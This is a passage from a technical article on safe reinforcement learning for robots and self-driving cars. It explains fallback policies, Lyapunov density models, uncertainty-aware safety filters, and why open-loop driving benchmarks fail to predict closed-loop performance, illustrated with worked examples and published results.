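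At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the estimated cost of taking the new policy's action and following $\hat\pi$ afterwards. If the total reaches the limit, $\hat\pi$ acts instead. For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the new policy may take an action with an estimated cost of 3 but not one with an estimated cost of 5.

The estimate is for $\hat\pi$, which stays fixed during training, so it avoids part of the moving-target problem. But the new policy can still take the robot to places where $\hat\pi$ has never had to recover. Rollouts in the model therefore end at the point of handover, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the return $\hat\pi$ would get from there. This teaches the new policy to avoid handovers when it can get a higher return without them.

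In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train $\hat\pi$, SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Its reward was about as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit, or higher. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, with the policy choosing an action 60 times a second. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and kept within the cost limit throughout. The limit applies to expected cost, so individual runs may still have exceeded it. The results are for the new policy together with its fallback, so they don't show that the new policy would be safe alone.

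For problems with a linear structure, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also uses a known safe policy, but runs it for whole episodes until the uncertainty about its cost is small enough. The number of these episodes grows only logarithmically with the length of training, and with high probability every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit.

A penalty also applies to harmless uncertainty. For example, several models may disagree about where a robot will stop on an empty floor, although none predicts a collision. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sampling several plausible dynamics models and requiring the policy to meet a tightened limit in each. They report safe learning in simulation and on robotic hardware. In a related approach, Liu and colleagues (2020) counted a step as unsafe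 if any network predicted a violation.

Their proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the real system everywhere. For a system with $d$ state variables, the required number of samples is

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-e^{-d\,(B^2/2+\phi)}\right)}$$

where $B$ bounds how far the real dynamics can depart from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 1$ and 95% confidence, four state variables require about 490,000 models, and HalfCheetah's 17 require about $4 \times 10^{22}$. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and say that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

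They also have to know $B$ in advance, and at least one policy must be safe under every system that $B$ allows. They write that no policy can be certified as safe without such prior knowledge. In the warehouse example, a $B$ chosen from slow driving could be too small to allow for wheels that suddenly lose their grip, so the guarantee would not cover the first fast corner.

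## Keeping a running system inside the states its data covers

Training can make a policy less likely to leave the states its data covers, but it does not check the policy's actions once it is running. A run-time filter checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out and replaces the ones it rejects. Testing only whether the current state looks familiar catches the problem too late, because a familiar state can lead unavoidably to an unfamiliar one, much as an irrecoverable state leads to a crash.

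The filter therefore needs a smaller set of states, where every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set. Control engineers call such a set control-invariant. A human who takes over may be able to rescue a system that has left the set, but an automatic fallback that learned from the same data often cannot.

### The worst density still to come

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a density model, a network that estimates how densely the data covers each state-action pair. Let $P(s,a)$ be that density and $E(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$, so rare pairs have high $E$. A plain density filter permits an action if $P(s,a) \ge c$ for some threshold $c$, or equivalently if $E(s,a) \le -\log c$.

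A Lyapunov density model (LDM) replaces $E$ with the highest value of $E$ that the system will meet from now on if it chooses its later actions as well as possible:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;E(s_t,a_t)$$

The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which give each state an "energy" that a controller can always keep from rising. $G$ has the same property, because after any action there is a next action whose $G$ is no higher. To calculate it for a deterministic system, set $G = E$ and repeatedly apply

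$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{E(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Each pass looks one step further ahead.

Suppose a cleaning robot reaches a junction. If it turns left, it comes to the top of a ramp, where it can only roll forward onto the ramp and then cannot get off. If it turns right, it goes through a corridor to a charging bay, where it can wait. During data collection, people usually switched the robot off as it rolled over the top of the ramp, so the data contains almost nothing from the ramp.

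| State and action | Share of data | $E$ | $G$ after one pass | $G$ after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 30% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 6.91 |
| Ramp top, roll forward | 30% | 1.20 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Ramp, keep rolling | 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Junction, turn right | 15% | 1.90 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Corridor, drive on | 12% | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Charging bay, wait | 12.9% | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

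With a threshold of 10%, the limit on $E$ or $G$ is 2.30. The density filter permits both turns, and a robot that prefers familiar actions goes left. Two steps later it is on the ramp with no permitted action. The LDM filter permits only the right turn at the junction, because the left turn's value of 6.91 is above the limit.

The dead end exists because the recordings stop. If they had continued, every robot that rolled over the top would have added data from the ramp. In a deterministic system, all the states reachable from a familiar state are unfamiliar if recordings end there or if the paths beyond it spread out so much that each has little data. Both are plausible in robotics, since people tend to stop recording when a task is finished or about to go wrong.

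A density filter that checked three steps ahead would also have avoided the ramp, but Kang and colleagues show that no fixed number of steps is always enough. For any planning horizon $H$, they construct a line of states on which the first $H$ steps towards higher reward are well covered, while every action after them has almost no data. By the time the planner's horizon reaches the end of the data, the data contains no action for turning back. The other direction leads to a well-covered state where the system can stay forever, and an exact LDM permits only that direction. Planners that use learned models often plan only 10 or 20 steps ahead, because longer plans need more computation and accumulate more model error.

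The states an LDM permits can be a small part of the data. Kang and colleagues calculated exact LDMs for a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, it covered the whole region, but mostly with actions too weak to stop the spiral, so the system could remain at high density only very close to the origin. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, most of the dense region remained usable. Having a lot of data on a state therefore helps little unless the data also covers the actions that would keep the system there.

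### What the guarantee depends on

If $G$ is exact and the first action satisfies $G \le -\log c$, the system can keep the density at or above $c$ forever. In practice, $P$ and $G$ are both learned. Kang and colleagues fit $G$ to recorded transitions with a modified reinforcement learning algorithm and train a policy network to find the action with the lowest $G$.

They also prove a version of the guarantee that allows for errors. Suppose that $E$ and $G$ practically coincide for any state the system reaches after $K$ steps. Then, for a system with discrete states and no discounting, there are actions that ensure

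$$\log P(s_t,a_t) \;\ge\; \log c \;-\; \frac{R\,K\,\epsilon_{\text{fit}}\,e^{\epsilon_p}}{c} \;-\; \epsilon_p$$

- $\epsilon_p$ is the largest error in the estimated log density of any state-action pair.
- $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the error from one pass of fitting $G$, averaged over the data.
- $R$ is the largest factor by which the density can rise between a starting pair and any pair reachable from it.

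With a threshold of 0.01, $R = 10$, $K = 20$, a fitting error of 0.001 and a perfect density model, the middle term is 20, and the guaranteed density falls from 0.01 to about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Keeping the guaranteed density above half the threshold would require a fitting error below 0.000035. A discount factor makes the analysis easier but weakens the guarantee over time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no learning errors, a threshold of 0.01 guarantees a density of only about 0.000003 after 100 steps.

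The assumption about $\epsilon_p$ is the hardest to justify, because it covers every pair, including those without data. Searching for the action with the lowest $G$ also tends to pick actions whose $G$ is underestimated, much as offline reinforcement learning picks overvalued actions. Kang and colleagues counter this with the penalty from conservative Q-learning, with its sign reversed so that it raises $G$ for actions outside the data.

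### Planning under a density limit

Kang and colleagues tested LDMs on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopper to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and dosing insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level. The hopper data consisted of about 8.5 million transitions from experts with noise added to their actions. At each step, the planner sampled 1,024 actions (8,000 for the lander), discarded those over the limit, and took the remaining one with the best predicted result. If none remained, a backup policy chose the action that looked most familiar by the measure in use.

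They compared the LDM with a density limit, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no limit. With each limit at its best threshold, the LDM earned the most reward on all three tasks over five random seeds. The planner without a limit rarely succeeded. The results agree with the theory, but the planner looked only one step ahead, the case in which a plain density limit should do worst. The researchers could find the best thresholds only by running the controllers, as with Tao and colleagues' threshold.

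### Filtering with a world model

Densities are difficult to estimate for a robot's camera images, or for the compressed states a world model derives from them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model's uncertainty instead. Its method, UNISafe, trains the world model on recordings with labels for visible failures, such as a falling block. The model compresses each image into a latent state $z$ and predicts the next latent state. A classifier gives each latent state a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure.

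An earlier filter, LatentSafe, used only this margin and failed where the world model had no data. In one demonstration, a simulated car must stay out of a region that it never enters in the training data. If the car drives in, the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted image looks ordinary, so checking whether the predicted state is familiar would not reveal the problem. UNISafe therefore measures uncertainty about the transition, using both the state and the action.

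To do this, it trains a separate ensemble of $K$ networks, each of which predicts a distribution $f_k$ over the next latent state. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k)$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the average entropy removes spread that all the networks expect, such as sensor noise. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread, $u$ is 0 if their averages agree, 0.12 if the averages differ by one standard deviation and 0.59 if they differ by three. A noisy but well-understood transition thus has low uncertainty.

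UNISafe then treats uncertain transitions as failures by combining the two signals into one margin:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}, \qquad V(z) = \min\Big\{\tilde\ell,\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The value $V$ works like FOCAL's hazard value with the sign reversed, so it is negative if the robot cannot avoid a failure. The recursion is the LDM's with the signs reversed, and it covers failures as well as unfamiliarity. Engineers call the calculation reachability analysis, and UNISafe approximates it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. In the ramp example, the ramp's high uncertainty would give it a negative margin, and the recursion would pass this back to the left turn.

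At run time, the filter has three options:

1. It lets the policy's action through if the predicted next state has a value above a small safety margin.
2. Otherwise it uses the fallback action with the highest predicted value, provided the uncertainty about that action is below the threshold.
3. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, it stops the robot and asks for human help.

In a test on a real robot arm, the filter kept working when the target block's colour changed, but stopped the robot when the scene changed much more. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a robot arm, but a helicopter or a car on a motorway would need a different one.

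### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

UNISafe sets the uncertainty threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data. In a simulated block-removal task, it uses 100 recordings that the world model was not trained on. It takes the 95th percentile of uncertainty within each recording, sorts the 100 results, and sets $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest. With at least 95% probability, no more than 5% of the transitions in a new recording from the same source will then exceed the threshold.

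This guarantee limits false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contains no examples of them. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, also warn that conformal guarantees fail once the data in operation differs from the calibration data. They focus on outside changes, such as denser traffic, but a new policy can break the same assumption through its own actions. The filter's interventions change the trajectories further.

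The threshold's exact value can matter a great deal. Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated car whose known dynamics let them calculate exactly which states were unsafe. The training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this share to 56%.

### Does the uncertainty help?

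In another test, the same car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed safe and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The table shows each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Random trajectories | LatentSafe (known failures only) | UNISafe (known failures and uncertainty) |
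|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Accounting for uncertainty helps most when the data contains few failures, as carefully collected robot data usually does. With 500 random trajectories, it makes no difference. With 50, UNISafe kept the car safe from 82% of 181 difficult starting points, compared with 63% for LatentSafe. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starting points, the figures were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe.

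In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained one filter on only 1,500 trajectories, all successful, and the others on 3,000. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting points.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
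| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but still failed in one attempt out of five. It overrode the policy on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. The variant in the last row failed slightly less often, mainly because it left many more attempts unfinished. Unfinished attempts also increased, from 4% to 28%, when UNISafe filtered a diffusion policy on this task. As a result, successes rose only from 52% to 57%, even though failures fell from 44% to 15%.

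Even with pessimistic training, the policy still benefited from the filter. A policy trained offline with an uncertainty penalty failed in 63% of attempts on the same task, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%.

A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data included 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed, with a filter free to override them. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can interrupt a dangerous sequence of movements. It doesn't show how often the filter would interfere with good movements, because every replayed sequence had ended in failure.

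### Barrier functions and a distance penalty

Fernando Castañeda and colleagues proposed in-distribution barrier functions in 2023. A barrier function is positive inside a permitted set of states, and a filter accepts an action only if the function's value will not fall too quickly. For example, the value might have to stay above 90% of its current level at each step. It can then approach zero but never become negative, so the system stays inside the set. Engineers traditionally choose the permitted set by hand, whereas the in-distribution version derives it from data. According to Seo and colleagues, the method works with learned latent states, takes only successful demonstrations as its safe set, and has no calibrated test for unfamiliar states. The "successes only" filter in the block-removal task uses the same kind of data, though it is not Castañeda's method. Its failure rate of 28%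 suggests that successes alone are a weak guide in that task.

A simpler option is to penalize unfamiliar plans. *Floodgates up to contain the DeePC and limit extrapolation* (Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu, 2025) applies this to data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans without an explicit dynamics model. DeePC builds each plan as a weighted sum of recorded stretches of inputs and outputs. In a linear system, any such sum is also a possible trajectory. Real systems are rarely linear everywhere, so a plan far outside the data can include outputs that the system would not produce.

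The regulariser adds a penalty to each planned step, proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance from the data:

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ contains recent inputs and outputs, which are used in place of the hidden state. Their mean and covariance in the data are $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. For a single quantity, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so a planned value three standard deviations away adds nine times the penalty weight. The planning problem remains a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

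Ramadan and colleagues simulated a small system whose nonlinear terms barely mattered in the recorded data. In each of 100 runs, they collected 200 steps under a simple controller and then ran DeePC. Standard DeePC became unstable every time. In one run they plot in detail, it reached states where the nonlinear terms were large, while the regularised version stayed in states like those in the data.

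The penalty slows the shift but, like MOPO's, does not rule it out. It also applies only to the planned steps (eight in this experiment), so a plan could still lead the system into a dead end later.

### Familiar dangers

Familiar states can be dangerous. A density limit would permit the ramp if the data contained enough crashes there. The DeePC penalty has the same weakness, although an engineer can add separate limits on inputs and outputs. Training only on successes avoids this problem, but then the filter has no examples of crashes.

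UNISafe addresses the ramp most directly, because its failure labels give the ramp a negative margin no matter how familiar it is. This depends on the quality of the labels, which cover only visible failures.

Kang and colleagues needed a similar correction in two of their three tasks. For the hopper and the lander, they manually assigned a very low density to points where an episode had ended early, for example in a fall. Part of the LDM's advantage on those tasks may come from this extra information, because the density limit they compared it with appears to have used the original estimates. The LDM also did best on the insulin task, without this correction.

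### Errors at the edge of the data

Density and uncertainty estimates are least reliable far from the data. A filter has some protection against this because, if it stops the system at the edge of the data, it never has to evaluate states far outside. But one large action can carry the system well past the edge, and the estimate for that action has to be right the first time. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction, as they might for the warehouse robot's first fast corner.

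The LDM's conservative penalty raises the values of unfamiliar actions, but its guarantee still assumes that the density error is bounded everywhere. UNISafe's calibration sets a sensible threshold for the uncertainty estimate but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even about familiar transitions and that their separate ensemble may not reflect the model's true uncertainty.

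The Mahalanobis distance is cruder but more dependable in this respect, because its formula makes it grow in every direction away from the data. But it treats the data as a single ellipsoid, so if the recordings form two separate clusters, it is smaller in the empty space between them than in either cluster.

### What staying inside costs

A system that stays in familiar states can't discover better ones elsewhere. With a lax density threshold, Kang and colleagues' simulated hopper exploited model errors and fell over. With an intermediate threshold it reached its target, and with the strictest it stayed in familiar states by standing still, so it made no progress. An LDM restricts the system no more than its density threshold requires, because $G$ defines the largest set in which the system can always stay above that threshold. Inside that set, the policy can still improve on its data by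 combining parts of different recordings.

Filters also reject unfamiliar states that are harmless. In the obstacle test, the simulated car could safely avoid the obstacle by leaving the mapped area, but the data didn't cover states outside it. To keep the filter from becoming too cautious, Seo and colleagues had to use the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside that area. On a real robot, someone would have to know in advance which unfamiliar places are safe.

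Collecting more data is the other way to enlarge the permitted set. Ramadan and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty weight to allow more exploration, while varying the inputs so that the new data is informative. Seo and colleagues propose using uncertainty to choose what to explore, which would send the robot towards the states its filter now avoids. As with the delivery robot's shortcut, no filter built from the existing recordings can guarantee that the robot's first visits to those states will be safe.

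## Why tests on recorded data miss failures in operation

Researchers had to run the policies to find the best thresholds for run-time filters and the best settings for offline training. Testing on recorded data would be cheaper and safer, since they could score any number of policies on one recording without risking a crash. But this open-loop testing keeps every policy in the states that the behaviour policy reached, so closed-loop shift cannot occur. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from driving.

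### What an open-loop score averages

The simplest open-loop score is an average error over $n$ recorded states:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\pi(s_i),a_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from $a_i$. More recordings make this average more precise, but it still covers only the states that the behaviour policy visits. A cost limit, however, applies in the states that the new policy visits.

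Even within a single state, the measured error can fail to reflect an action's consequences. If a human waited behind a parked van, a planner that safely passes it gets a large error. A steering error of two degrees gets the same penalty in an empty car park as on a narrow bridge. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the difference in states as only one of four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. The others are that open-loop metrics often penalise valid alternatives, that they usually leave out the reactions of other road users, and that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator and chance.

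### A steady error and a noisy one

Suppose three planners each choose, ten times a second, how far to move a car sideways. The human driver in the recordings stays exactly in the centre of the lane, so the correct movement in every recorded state is zero. The car leaves its lane when it is 1 metre from the centre.

- Planner A moves the car 1 cm to the right at every step.
- Planner B makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm, but it also removes 20% of the car's current offset at every step.
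- Planner C makes the same random errors as B and never corrects the offset.

| Planner | Typical error on the recordings | What happens when it drives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm | Leaves the lane after 10 seconds |
| B | 5 cm | Stays within about 8 cm of the centre most of the time and practically never leaves the lane |
| C | 5 cm | Leaves the lane after about 40 seconds on average |

The open-loop score ranks A first, although A is the worst driver. B and C get the same score because the recorded offset is always zero, which makes B's correction zero too.

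A better metric can fix part of this. If we add up the errors over 100 steps before measuring their size, A's total is 100 cm, while B's and C's errors partly cancel and typically total about 50 cm. This correctly ranks A last, but B and C still tie. To distinguish them, the test needs to include states in which the car is off centre.

### Steering errors and driving success

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared steering networks' errors on recorded driving with how well they drove. A varied set of networks was trained in the CARLA simulator, and each attempted 25 trips through a simulated town. The errors were only weakly correlated with driving quality. Some networks with very low error drove catastrophically, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

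Using better metrics improved the correlation. One of these metrics adds up errors over time, as in the example above, and gives them more weight at higher speeds. The best metrics correlated with driving performance over 60% better than mean squared error did. Measuring error on images from cameras that faced 30 degrees to the left and right also helped, probably because these images resemble what a car sees after it has turned off course, which is the information missing from the comparison of B and C.

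*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that this experiment used only CARLA's simplest towns and manoeuvres and considered only steering. Newer planners output a path for the next few seconds, and for years researchers scored them by its distance from the human's path in nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount a 2024 finding by Zhiqi Li and colleagues that a small network could match the best nuScenes results using only the car's own speed and acceleration. Most cars keep moving in much the same way for a few seconds, so their current motion predicts their path well. A planner could therefore match the best scores on this metric without any input that would let it detect a pedestrian and stop.

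Some newer tests separate blind planners from camera-based ones more clearly than others. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) compares one of each. On the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real recordings, the blind planner scored 65.6, the camera-based one 85.4 and human drivers 94.5. On a Waymo benchmark that uses human ratings of planned paths, the corresponding scores were 7.31, 7.51 and 8.10, so cameras seemed to make little difference.

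Open-loop and closed-loop rankings can disagree even among planners that take their surroundings into account. Wang and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Daniel Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how far a planner's path was from the human's and how well it drove in closed loop. In that year's competition on the nuPlan benchmark, the planner ranked first in open loop did poorly in closed loop.

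### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM still scores one four-second plan at a time, but it checks the plan against rules instead of only comparing it with the human's path. Its main score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the planner avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A serious violation of either reduces the whole score to zero. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

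Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both benchmarks. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the planners in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

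| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The full score is clearly a better guide than distance from the human's path, the older metric. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 for distance across seven planners, but its data gives about −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners.

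Eight planners are also too few to show which part of the NAVSIM score predicts best. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.5 to 0.98 for the full score and about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision score. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. The driving score can also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner.

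SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because they also say that the protocol behind these scores reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit.

The study's main limitation for safety is that it compares collisions in NAVSIM with an overall driving score, so it doesn't show whether a planner that avoids collisions in the open-loop test also avoids them when it drives. A planner could gain more points from completing its routes than it loses from occasional collisions.

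Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of the same planner. According to Wang and colleagues, a Waymo team found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together predictably as one family of models grew, but this relationship did not hold across different architectures.

### Good plans, failed turns

A driving model can score well on a sophisticated open-loop test and still fail at turns when it has to drive them. *LaWanle* tested six released driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86% to 95% of their plans for turns in NAVSIM succeeded under a strict rule. When the same four had to drive the turns in the simulators, they passed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

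One comparison comes close to measuring closed-loop shift directly. When a driving model called garage was placed at the human driver's recorded positions inside junctions, the point it planned to reach two seconds later was more than 1 metre from the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from its own states, the share rose to 12%. Part of this increase would occur even if its planning were no worse, because a car that has already drifted starts nearer the 1-metre limit.

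Small heading errors mattered more than small position errors. On turns that three models normally passed, the researchers moved or rotated the car at the entrance to the junction. A sideways shift of 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. A rotation of 4 degrees, in the worse direction for each model, caused failures on 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. In a second test, they corrected the plans on failed turns by the car's current heading error, usually less than 2 degrees. This rescued about half of those turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued very few.

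Testing whether a planner recovers after the car is pushed off course can also mislead. The researchers gave their own planner extra training on recoveries. It then passed 23 of 27 turns with an artificial disturbance, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the recovery examples. When driving the turns undisturbed, it did no better than that version on any of the three benchmarks, so the mistakes it made by itself evidently differed from those in the test.

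### Covariate shift is only part of the gap

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, try to explain why planners that do well in open-loop tests drive badly. Their platform converts recorded scenes to run in the MetaDrive simulator, where planners trained elsewhere can drive through them. They distinguish two causes, which they call observational domain shift and objective mismatch.

Observational domain shift means that the images look different from those in training. One experiment isolated this shift by keeping the car's states fixed and changing only the images. The planners' errors rose sharply, but a network that adjusted the planners' internal representation of the images recovered most of the lost performance.

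The researchers attribute most of the gap to objective mismatch. Open-loop training optimises a complete plan, but in operation the car carries out only the first part before it plans again, and its errors affect the next plan. Several planners generate many candidate plans and use a learned score to choose one. These planners drove better when the researchers used the benchmark's true metric to choose instead, and the advantage grew once the simulation ran longer than the planning horizon. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores also fell quickly beyond four seconds.

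Despite this finding, closed-loop distribution shift could still be the main cause, because their definition of objective mismatch includes that shift. The definition compares a planner trained in the states it reaches with one trained in the expert's states, and the two also differ in their training objective and in how often the car replans. The experiment with the true metric also changes the visited states, because it changes which plans the car follows.

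In slides for *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary test that replaced the planner's own states with recorded ones. They conclude that compounding error matters more than errors in the simulated images. The two groups agree that the images are not the main problem. They use different but overlapping terms for the rest of the problem.

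*BridgeSim* also gives the example of DiffusionDriveV2, which extends an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, with reinforcement learning on an open-loop reward. DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, but in eight-second drives it scored 29.8, compared with 43.3 for DiffusionDrive and 91.1 for the human driver. The recorded traffic in these drives did not react to the car, so the reactions of other drivers cannot explain the drop.

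Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy that rescores candidate plans during the drive and keeps the old plan unless a new one is better. Together with the image correction, it raised the score of their best planner, RAP, from 52.1 to 80.9, though part of RAP's comfort score fell by half. The improvement is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because the rescoring uses much the same measures as the final test and assumes that the car has an accurate map and knows how fast nearby vehicles are moving.

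### Experts who see more than their students

A student can also fail because it lacks information that the expert used. The usual expert in CARLA is a program that reads the simulator's internal state, so it can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. A student with cameras sees only the van, and may learn to brake for vans in general or to ignore them. The student makes this error even in states the expert visits, but averaging the error over many ordinary frames can hide it.

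Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert to match what the student can perceive. The new expert ignores road users outside the student's view, slows down when visibility is poor and leaves more room when speeds are hard to judge. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each expert. They also changed how the student receives its route, because a single target point often didn't make clear which lane to take. The table gives average driving scores over three training runs.

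| Training | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the student can perceive | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Same expert, clearer route information | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The new expert drove about as well as the old one, so the gain did not come from generally better demonstrations. Matching the student's view may not explain all of the gain either, because an expert that leaves larger safety margins could make a student safer even if the student copies it no more accurately.

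The original student tended to steer straight at its next target point. This flaw in how it used its inputs sometimes took it into other traffic, but it also partly compensated for closed-loop shift by bringing the student back after it had drifted. The changes to the route information weakened this tendency, which reduced most kinds of infraction but increased deviations from the route.

With more data and sensors, the final student completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction, while the expert completed 96.6%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference largely to compounding errors and the student's inability to recover after leaving the route.

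A good open-loop score followed by bad driving is therefore weak evidence for closed-loop shift. Showing that shift is responsible requires comparing the same policy's errors in recorded states and in the states it reaches itself, or changing the training states while holding everything else constant. *LaWanle* includes a test of the second kind. It trained a lane-keeping model to turn, first on driving logs and then with DAgger in a simulator. The logs raised the share of turns the model passed on that simulator from 19% to 51%, and the closed-loop stage raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples labelled in the model's own states reduced the share by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Those examples clearly helped, but ordinary training on logs contributed more.

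### Choosing a checkpoint and testing in a world model

The same problem affects the choice of a checkpoint, a version of the policy saved during training. Engineers often pick the one with the lowest validation loss. In the simulated control system that Simchowitz and colleagues studied, a cloned policy performed worse in operation as training went on, while its validation loss fell, so this rule would have picked a poor version. The same can happen with a robot arm if its validation data contains only successful demonstrations, because the loss is then a poor measure of recovery after a missed grasp.

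Trying every checkpoint on a real robot takes time, so researchers have begun to test policies inside learned world models. The policy acts, the model predicts the next images, and a classifier or a person judges whether the predicted attempt succeeded. This test is closed-loop, but the policy responds to the model's predictions rather than to the real world. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that a plausible video doesn't prove that a model captures the effects of a robot's actions.

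Errors in the world model can make the measured success rate useless. If the model turns a share $f$ of real failures into successes and a share $m$ of real successes into failures, a policy with a true success rate of $p$ gets a measured rate of

$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For the robot world model that Xu and colleagues tested, $f$ was 79% and $m$ about 31%, or 30% and 38% after extra training on altered demonstrations. If the same error rates applied to a new policy's attempts, its measured success would be as follows:

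| True success rate | Measured in the original model | Measured after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 30% |
| 50% | 74% | 46% |
| 90% | 70% | 59% |
| 100% | 69% | 62% |

The original model would score a policy that always fails higher than one that always succeeds. After the extra training, the ranking is right, but the scores are still far from the true rates.

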